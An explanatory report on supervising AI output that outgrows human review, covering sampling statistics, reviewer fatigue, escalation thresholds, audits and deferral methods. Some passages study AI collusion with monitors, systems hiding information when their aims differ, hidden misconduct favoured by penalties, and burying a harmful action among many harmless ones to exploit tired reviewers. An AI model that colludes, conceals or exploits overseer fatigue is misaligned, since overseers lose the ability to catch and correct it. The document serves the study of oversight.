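# Scalable Oversight of Many AI Outputs by Overseers with Limited Attention

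## What is the problem of overseeing more AI outputs than people can read?

People usually supervise an AI system by reading its outputs, such as answers, legal summaries or edits to a program, and judging whether they are sound. They then accept them, reject them or send them back. This works while the system produces roughly as much as people can read, but some systems now produce far more. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods of supervising AI systems well when human supervision is scarce or the work is hard to judge.

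An *output* is one item that someone could review, such as an answer, a code change or an action. An *overseer* is a person or AI system that judges outputs, and a *reviewer* is a human overseer. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf the overseers work, such as the head of a software department or a regulator. An overseer's *capacity* is the number of outputs they can review carefully in a given period.

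Suppose that AI systems produce *n* outputs in a month and that *m* overseers can review *k* outputs each, or *mk* in total. The principal has time to check only a small number, *k*₀, personally. The problem arises when *mk* is far smaller than *n*.

Suppose a software company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) make 100,000 code changes a month. The company has 20 reviewers who can each read 100 changes carefully, so they read 2,000 changes, or 2%. Assume that 1% of the changes, or 1,000, are defective, and that ten of those are severely harmful because they let intruders in or wipe customers' records. These numbers are invented. If the reviewers pick their 2,000 changes at random and catch every defect in what they read, they will find about 20 of the 1,000 defects. In roughly four months out of five, they will read none of the ten harmful changes.

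Reading every change with the same care would take 1,000 reviewers. If the existing 20 tried to skim them all instead, each would have 5,000 changes to read. In a working month of 160 hours, that leaves just under two minutes per change, compared with more than an hour and a half for careful reading.

There is also a gap between *mk* and *k*₀. The reviewers return 2,000 verdicts, but the principal can redo only a handful and has to trust the rest. Cheap AI overseers could raise *mk* until it matches *n*, but the principal would then have 100,000 verdicts and no more time to check them than before.

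A reading rate of 2% is plausible. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, disclosed in its share prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). If engineers read every line in 2024 and spend as much time reading now, they would get through about one line in 45, or 2.2%.

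That comparison is rough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the increase for the typical engineer at eightfold in the second quarter, but cautioned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality and overstate the gain in productivity. The caveat matters less for oversight, since a reviewer has to read useless lines as well as useful ones. Output other than code is growing too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run more experiments because they keep coding agents working all day, often several at once.

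### Scarce supervision, or work too hard to judge

Writers on AI safety use "scalable oversight" for two different problems, often without saying which.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes the problem as a scarcity of time for human evaluation. Its example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot's makers would like to train it on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Anyone could tell whether an office is clean in that time, but nobody has a few hours for every training example. The makers therefore rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may learn to sweep the mess under the rug.

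They framed this as a learning problem. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In their "semi-supervised" version, the system receives the reward for only a small fraction of its attempts but is judged on all of them. It therefore has to learn which easily obtained signals predict the thorough evaluation, and when they stop predicting it. For example, they suggested revealing the reward on a random 10% of attempts and testing whether the system learns nearly as fast as it would with the reward on every attempt.

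In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its human supervisors at most of the skills a task calls for. A person with no medical training who has to judge a model's medical advice faces this problem. The task is difficult because the person lacks expertise, so a few more hours would not help much.

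To study the problem before such systems existed, the researchers used a design called sandwiching. They chose tasks where the model knew more than the participants but less than an expert, let the participants work with the model, and scored the results against what experts know. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions in one of two tasks, with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes. One task used specialist exam questions, and the other used questions about a short story. People with the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each because that person did too well unaided.

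Any educated reader of English could have answered the questions in the short-story task after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes. The researchers made the task hard by allowing only five minutes. This matters for the definitions because half of an experiment about systems that outperform people actually tested people who were short of time.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of having people evaluate AI behaviour often and the complexity of that behaviour as sources of the problem. They need different remedies. Hiring 980 more reviewers would solve the software company's shortage of reviewers, but it wouldn't help with a change that no reviewer can understand.

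### Why volume can bind before difficulty

The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that scarcity is the more central of the two problems. An AI project has to oversee many actions, so it must decide how much human labour to use on each one, and that amount will be a tiny share of the project's budget. An action therefore escapes detection if it is too subtle to catch in the time allotted, even if people could work it out with much more time.

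In code review, for example, a reviewer judging a change has to know its purpose, understand the surrounding program, and look at the tests the agent added. The reviewer can also read the full record of what the agent did. Someone with an hour and a half would miss a flaw that takes three days of this work to find. The essay concedes that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where an adequate check would take more work than the entire project.

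Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, similarly argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code, with fewer human review comments per line. The lower rate of comments is only weak evidence for their argument by itself, because better code would also attract fewer comments.

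AI systems already do some kinds of work better than people, but that does not mean the work is too difficult for people to assess. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average. A person can judge that result easily enough by timing the code and running the checks.

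The objection is stronger where no such test exists. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives the example of AI safety research, where AI-generated solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate, and where training tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. So "volume first" is probably right about most outputs but wrong about some important ones.

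The two problems are also connected, because harder outputs take longer to review, which lowers *k*. If a careful review took two full days, each of the 20 reviewers would manage ten changes a month instead of 100, and the share that people read would fall from 2% to 0.2%. In the extreme case, where nobody could judge an output in any amount of time, *k* would be zero.

Volume can also lower the quality of review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which agents outpace the people checking them, who tire and start to approve by reflex. This state can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly breaks.

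### Reviewing to train, to approve and to audit

How much the unread 98% matters depends on what the reviews are for.

Much of the research literature concerns oversight for training. Reviewers label outputs, for instance by scoring them or choosing between two answers, and developers adjust the system to earn better labels. Nobody needs to read every output, provided that what the system learns from the labelled ones carries over to the rest. The essay on oversight as a quantitative problem raises the possibility that a few expensive labels might even work better than many cheap ones for large models, if they turn out to learn more from each example. The danger is consistent error, because a reviewer who always overlooks the same fault teaches the system that the fault is acceptable.

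Reviewing an output to approve it before it takes effect is a different job. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that once a system is in use, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer. A good average over many answers doesn't help that person if this one is wrong. Speed also matters, because an overseer can reach enough verdicts per month (throughput) and still take so long over each one (latency) that an agent sits idle waiting for it.

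The software company cannot have a person approve every change, because the queue waiting for a careful reader would grow by 98,000 a month. It has to let most changes through automatically and pass a few to a reviewer, a step called *escalation*. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the choice of when to escalate as a trade-off between the delay and attention each interruption takes and the risk that the agent, left to decide, makes an error nobody can undo. Commercial pressure pushes towards fewer interruptions. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

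An audit happens afterwards, so it cannot stop a harmful change from taking effect, but the auditor can spend a week on one item and learn how often things go wrong and why. Anthropic audited the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of them before release. Such a reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

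Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people as well as code. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks those responsible to explain it without AI help. If they cannot, development of that piece stops until they can. The auditors check only a sample of the work, so the effort required stays modest.

An audit may be good enough for most of the 1,000 defective changes in the example, since someone can fix an ordinary bug next month, but it probably comes too late for the ten harmful ones.

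### Ways to stretch attention, and ways overseers fail

Methods for getting more oversight from limited attention fall into four broad groups. A principal can *select* which outputs people read, either at random or because they look suspicious. The principal can *share* the reviewing among many people, and must then decide how many should read each output. With two readers per change, the 20 reviewers cover 1% of the changes instead of 2%. The overseers can have AI systems *argue* in a *debate*, where two systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them, ideally after reading only the point in dispute. The principal can also *layer* the work, with AI overseers reading most of the outputs and people overseeing the AI overseers. Layering is one form of *recursive oversight*, which also includes splitting a task into parts small enough to judge.

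All of these leave the principal relying on someone else's verdicts. Even honest overseers can fail the principal if they have *correlated errors*, meaning that several of them tend to make mistakes on the same outputs. Extra opinions then add little. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests that correlated errors may be a worse problem among AI systems than among people, because the systems share training data and often the same underlying model.

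Overseers may also *misreport*, which means giving a verdict they don't believe or haven't done the work to support. For example, a tired reviewer may click "approve" on a change without opening it. A principal can check for this by mixing *planted test items*, outputs whose correct verdict is already known, into the reviewer's ordinary work. With AI overseers, the concern goes beyond laziness. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the question of what a system will choose to reveal when its aims differ from those of the people relying on it.

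*Collusion* is coordination against the principal's interest, either among overseers or between an overseer and the system it oversees. The same agenda lists preventing collusion between AI agents and their monitors as an open problem. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) proposes one defence: making more agents responsible for each outcome than are likely to conspire.

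## How much can human reviewers take in, and what do they miss?

The software company example assumed that reviewers notice every defect in the changes they read, so its reviewers found 20 defects in their 2,000 changes. Real reviewers miss many defects, and they seem to look less closely when they have more to review.

### Missing defects in work that looks right

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained a mistake that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic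 functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. If the software company's reviewers did equally well, they would find about eight of the 20 defects in front of them. That rate won't transfer exactly, because it depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another.

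In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the required check, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge exposed this. A participant who did not spot the fault by reading the code had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance was not zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not see what it meant.

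Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent making the repair, but the gap still suggests that good review is slow. Advanced programmers also fixed more of the silent defects than beginners did (57% compared with 17%), although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

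Professionals rely on similar signs that the work is fine. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. Much of the oversight they described came before the agent wrote anything, when they set limits on what it could do, drafted a plan with it and split the work into small pieces. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking afterwards, using four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed, and trusted the agent where they did not know enough to judge. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

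The experiment's silent defects were designed so that the second of these shortcuts, trusting the tests, would not catch them. Still, some of the developers were careful where it mattered. One said of code that was part of a larger system, "I read every single line," while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The interviews also help explain why reviewing an agent's code takes so long. Developers found it harder to follow code they hadn't written. When they asked the agent for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again, since it might have altered something else. A change that needs two corrections therefore needs three readings, which uses up more of a reviewer's capacity, *k*. The sample was narrow, as 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The interviews also date from July and August 2025, and the participants mostly gave their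 agents small tasks, so developers who now hand over a day's work at a time have more to read.

### Fatigue, trust and rare targets

In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied the work of radar operators and found that people watching for faint, occasional signals miss more of them after the first half-hour. This effect, called vigilance decline, occurs even when the task is easy and the watcher is trying.

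Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews the research on it and two related habits. People who see a system's answer before forming their own tend to drift towards it (anchoring), and people who work with a reliable system stop monitoring it (complacency). Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed people before their experiment, and one of them described complacency this way: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

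A single success may be enough to make people relax. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the second group had only six people.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare, because they learn to give up sooner when they almost never find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

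The 30% figure comes from scanning images and shouldn't be applied to reading code, which is a different task. But the direction of the effect is worrying for the software company, where one change in 100 is defective. In the experiment with the coding agent, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third had a visible one, so participants had much more reason to be suspicious than a working reviewer does. Better AI systems also make the reviewer's job harder in one respect, because people are likely to miss a larger share of the remaining defects as defects become rarer.

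### What reviewers do when the load doubles

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. The company measured productivity by the number of code changes per engineer that were merged, or accepted into its software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of its developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 changes a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

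The number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company coped mainly by having AI systems review more of the changes, up from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%.

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, so a silent approval doesn't prove carelessness. But the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, and a larger number of longer changes would probably give reviewers more to comment on.

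Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters ending in June 2026, across more than 2,000 repositories from 224 organisations. In the later period, the typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate on changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% on other changes.

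A contributor who submits 2.83 times as much code and gets 36% to 46% as many comments per line receives between 1.0 and 1.3 times as many comments in total as before. This estimate is crude, because it combines a median with a pooled average and the comment rate covers only reviewed changes. But it is consistent with the three commented reviews a month at the other company. In both places, human reviewers seem to have had a roughly fixed capacity for commenting, which they spread over more code as the volume grew.

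The comment rate fell almost as far on changes with no traced AI use, which is evidence against the explanation that comments became rarer only because AI-written code was cleaner. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because some of these changes must also contain AI-written code. The researchers could trace AI use in only 17% of all changes, and they call that figure a minimum.

The share of changes that received any human review moved much less. It stayed at about 80% for changes without traceable AI use and was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with it. A manager who tracked only sign-offs would have seen little wrong. The exception was 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, at least 300 in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% later, although the fall was smaller among projects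 that were active throughout.

### What reversion rates can and cannot show

Thinner review does not seem to have increased the share of bad changes at the company that doubled its output. Developers can revert a bad change by submitting another that undoes it, and He and colleagues found that reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, but changes per developer rose by 1.8 times. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

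The researchers read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If the large volume of new code had immediately crashed the product, people would have reverted it. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people no longer looked for.

A revert only happens, however, when somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. In an invented example, a company makes 50,000 changes, of which 500, or 1%, are defective. People notice and revert half of the defective changes, or 250, so the reversion rate is 0.5%. Output then doubles to 100,000 changes and the defect rate doubles to 2%, which makes 2,000 defects. People are now reading less closely, and they notice and revert only a quarter of the defective changes, or 500. The reversion rate is still 0.5%, but the number of defects left in the software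 has risen from 250 to 1,500.

Nothing suggests that this happened at the company in the study, but the company's reversion rate could not have revealed it. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses defects, service incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. It is weakest at detecting the failures that most need oversight, such as a security hole that goes unnoticed until an intruder finds it.

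### When more review makes things less safe

If reviewers tire, sending them more outputs can lower the quality of every later review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simple model of a reviewer who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *ℓ* is the number of actions escalated to the reviewer so far and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. (*C* plays the part of *k* here, over a single run of work.) Up to *C* the reviewer catches everything. Each action after that lowers the probability by two percentage points until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect up to the 25th action, catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th, and catches only 20% from the 65th onwards.

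Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing software or deleting files, and labelled 83 of them too dangerous to run without a person's approval. An AI guard scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action can therefore run because the guard lets it through or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Turan tried every threshold at each of three reviewer capacities.

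| Reviewer's capacity (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the reviewer with a capacity of 25, about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates everything, and about 35 when it escalates 64%. Safety plotted against the share of actions escalated forms an inverted U. Safety rises at first because the reviewer sees more of the dangerous actions, then falls as the reviewer tires.

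The formula also shows when an extra escalation is worthwhile. If an action has a probability *p* of being dangerous, escalating it prevents, on average, *p* × *r* dangerous actions. It also pushes every later action one place down the queue. If *D* dangerous actions are still to come while the reviewer is tiring, each becomes two percentage points more likely to get through, so an average of 0.02 × *D* more will do so. With ten such actions to come, that average is 0.2. If the reviewer still catches 80%, the escalation prevents more dangerous actions than it lets through only when *p* is above one in four.

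These results come from a simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, so the inverted U follows from an assumption, as the paper acknowledges. Several other features are unrealistic. A fresh reviewer in the model never errs, whereas the participants who worked with the coding agent missed most of the silent defects. The simulated reviewer never recovers from fatigue, though real reviewers take breaks and go home. Two-thirds of the actions are dangerous because Turan deliberately chose hard cases. The figures of 64% and 72% apply only to this set of actions and this curve, and don't show how much a real company should escalate.

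The direction of the result is more believable than the numbers, because it depends only on reviewers becoming less reliable as their load grows. That appears to have happened at the company whose developers doubled their output. Someone who wanted a harmful action approved could exploit this by burying the request among many harmless ones.

Even rested reviewers differ on what counts as dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one rated 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. These reviewers were simulated, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much human reviewers would disagree. But it means that some apparent misses are disagreements about how much risk to accept.

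### Do agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents also does damage that lasts longer than fatigue, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that when a machine takes over routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, and is then least able to step in when the machine fails. On this argument, a reviewer who no longer writes code would slowly lose the ability to judge it. More people are becoming exposed to this risk. Engineers at Anthropic, for instance, report that their work is shifting towards managing AI systems.

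Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. Consistent reviewer errors are a danger whenever reviews are used for training, but here the system's own outputs help cause the errors.

The best evidence for a loss of skill comes from people who are still learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. This is a serious finding for anyone who expects today's beginners to become reviewers. It is weaker evidence about experts, who may keep skills they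 already have. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on surveys, developers' own accounts, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these measures whether people who have reviewed an agent's work for a year catch fewer mistakes than before.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up.

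The experiment with silent defects offers some support for the objection. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their results from the first. They did not check more often in the second round, but they aimed their checks better and better understood the results of those checks. People who often gave AI agents long tasks at work were also no worse at finding defects than people who rarely did, which is some evidence against the idea that using agents quickly wears away the skill.

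This evidence is thin as well. The study lasted one session, and 36 people could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference between heavy and light users of agents. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. Participants' confidence hardly changed after they saw their mistakes, and they were still almost as sure of the code they got wrong as of the code they got right. The feedback that may have helped them is also scarce at work, because reviewers can't be told about defects that no one has found.

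Accountability may make reviewers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, and they hope their proposed audits will have the same effect on researchers.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also suggest having reviewers write down their own judgement before seeing the agent's, to prevent anchoring. Most of these remedies take reviewing time, so a company that adopts them will review fewer outputs in the short run. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on the AI.

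## Which outputs should people check, a random sample or the suspicious ones?

A company whose reviewers can read only 2% of its code changes can select them at random or select the ones that look dangerous. A random sample resembles the whole, so reviewers can use it to estimate how common defects are. Reading the changes that look dangerous should turn up more defects, but it reveals little about the changes that look safe. Most companies will need some of each, in a proportion that depends on what they want the reviews to achieve.

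### What a random sample can show

Suppose people review a randomly chosen share *s* of all outputs, and *d* of the outputs are bad. Any particular bad output escapes review with probability 1 − *s*, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *s*)ᵈ. The probability that the reviewers read at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵈ

At the software company, *s* is 2% and ten changes are severely harmful, so the probability that people read at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. To raise it to 95%, they would have to read about 26% of all changes, which would take about 260 reviewers instead of 20. Even then, they would read only two or three of the ten harmful changes in an average month.

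A similar calculation shows how many bad outputs there could be when a sample contains none. If a fraction *p* of all outputs is bad, the probability of finding nothing wrong in *r* reviews is (1 − *p*)ʳ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is roughly 3/*r*. For 2,000 clean reviews it is 0.15%, or 150 out of 100,000 changes. Reviewers could therefore find nothing wrong in a month with 150 defective changes, including all ten of the harmful ones.

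Random sampling does much better with common faults. If the reviewers find 20 defects in 2,000 changes, the 95% confidence interval for the defect rate runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, which is precise enough to notice if the rate triples. This precision depends almost entirely on how many changes people read, rather than their share of the total. Random sampling therefore remains a good way to measure AI output as it grows, but it becomes less effective at stopping individual failures. If the company's output grew to a million changes a month, 2,000 reviews would measure the defect rate just as well as before, but the chance of reading any particular harmful change would drop from 2% to 0.2%.

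If reviewers recognise only a fraction *q* of the bad outputs they read, then *s* becomes *sq* and *r* becomes *rq*. If *q* is 39%, as in the experiment with silent defects, the chance of catching at least one of the ten harmful changes falls from 18% to 7.5%, and a sample in which reviewers find no defects is compatible with about 385 defects instead of 150.

### Audits that deter

Checks can also prevent misconduct among people who know that they might be checked. Suppose that someone would gain *g* from cutting a corner, that the principal audits each piece of work with probability *a*, and that an audit that exposes the misconduct brings a penalty *F*. On average, misconduct doesn't pay if

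*a* × *F* > *g*

With a 2% audit rate, the penalty has to be more than 50 times the gain to deter misconduct. If auditors recognise only 39% of the misconduct they look at, it has to be about 128 times the gain. Penalties that large are often impossible, since a company can do little more to a contractor than dismiss them.

The calculation also requires the principal to stick to the announced rate rather than decide case by case whether an audit is worth the effort. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses a principal who commits in advance to audit probabilities, with either a fixed budget or a fixed cost per audit. When several patterns of behaviour would be stable, it assumes that the agents settle on the one that is worst for the principal. This seems prudent when the budget is fixed, because each agent may become less likely to be audited as more of them misbehave. Under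 one further assumption, the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the agents' reports before setting the probabilities.

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits as a deterrent in a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that the chance of a government audit had risen from 4% to 100%. Engineers later estimated what each road had cost to build, and Olken compared their estimates with what the villages reported spending. Announcing the audits reduced missing expenditure, the gap between the two figures, by about eight percentage points, which was more than enough to justify the cost of the audits.

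The engineers' estimates make this evidence unusually good, because a drop in the corruption auditors reported could have meant that officials were hiding it better. But the experiment compared rare audits with guaranteed ones, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company raised its audit rate from 2% to 4%. A company with 100,000 changes a month also can't carefully audit every one.

Olken also encouraged villagers to take part in monitoring, which had little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalyzed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that this encouragement reduced missing expenditure in villages without an audit but not in villages with one. They argue that credible monitoring from above can discourage people from monitoring for themselves. If the same is true of software companies, adding auditors could make ordinary reviewers less careful.

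Village officials can lose money or their reputation, while an AI system in reinforcement learning is penalised with a lower reward for a particular attempt. Training then makes the behaviour in that attempt less likely, even if the system doesn't know the audit rate or fear being caught. If cutting corners earns an extra *g* each time and loses *F* with probability *a*, it changes the average reward by *g* − *aF*. Training tends to weaken the habit if this is negative. After training ends, a penalty affects the system only if developers use the result to train it again, though it can still affect the people who supply or run the system.

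Under the formula, a rare, heavy penalty should work as well as a frequent, light one if *a* × *F* is the same. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this by holding *a* × *F* constant and varying the audit rate. The language model was trained on an automated score, with audits that used a more trusted one. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the trained model's win rate, as assessed by a judge, by 3.9 percentage points. A plausible reason is that many training steps contain no penalty when audits are rare. The effect is modest, but it is a reason not to rely on a few severe penalties.

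Penalties can also favour misconduct that is harder to see. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) finds that rewarding honest reports of unsolvable tasks can counter this in a model of training.

### Sending the suspicious outputs to people

The usual alternative to random sampling is to escalate outputs whose risk score exceeds a threshold, as the AI guard in Turan's simulation did. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In that simulation, the penalty is 50 units for allowing an action that should have been blocked and one unit for escalating a safe action. With those penalties, it is worth escalating any action that has more than a 2% chance of being one that should be blocked.

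A threshold is only useful if the scores separate good outputs from bad ones. Turan's guard could not separate them on deliberately difficult actions. To let no dangerous action through automatically, it had to escalate almost every safe one too.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much the quality of the ranking matters. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was in each answer. Answers at or above a confidence threshold counted as accepted, and the rest as escalated. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

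*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of answers accepted automatically, *a* is now the share of those that are right, and *h* is the share of escalated cases that reviewers get right.

The researchers picked a threshold for each system using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that the arrangement was at least 76% reliable. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on the first half, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases to qualify, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5. At 100,000 cases a month, GPT-5.4 would need 9,600 more reviews.

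Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted which of its answers were wrong better than GPT-5.4's did. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers Sonnet 5 did not send for human review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. A threshold can only fall between confidence levels that a system uses, so most systems ended up with more review than the target required. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen ranked its answers better, but people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five confidence levels and met the target only when a person reviewed every case.

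No clinicians reviewed the escalated cases, either. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, regardless of how many there were or how hard they were. GPT-5.4 would no longer qualify if reviewers got fewer than 80.5% right, and Sonnet 5 would no longer qualify below 67.7%. Better ranking therefore also left more room for human error, but it could not make up for weak answers. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

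### Deferring within a fixed capacity

A threshold doesn't depend on how many reviewers are available. If 8,000 changes exceed it in a month when reviewers can read only 2,000, someone still has to choose which 2,000 to read. Researchers have started to build limits on reviewer capacity into methods for "learning to defer", in which a system is trained to decide which cases to pass to a person.

The limit on how many cases each reviewer can check matters most when reviewers differ in skill. In an invented example, Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and a 90% chance on the second. Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Ana is the better choice for both cases, but each reviewer has time for only one. If Ana takes the first case and Ben takes the second, they reach 1.55 correct verdicts on average. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.8, because Ben no longer has the one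 he is bad at.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method that solves this problem for large batches. One model estimates how likely an automatic decision is to be right, and another estimates the same for each reviewer on each case. A solver then searches for the assignment of cases that has the best expected result without exceeding any reviewer's capacity. The second model can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, which are usually all a company has. Training also gives more weight to cases where a mistake would do more harm.

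The researchers tested DeCCaF on alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average, a worthwhile but small saving. Real analysts may be harder to predict than the simulated ones, whose errors followed a formula.

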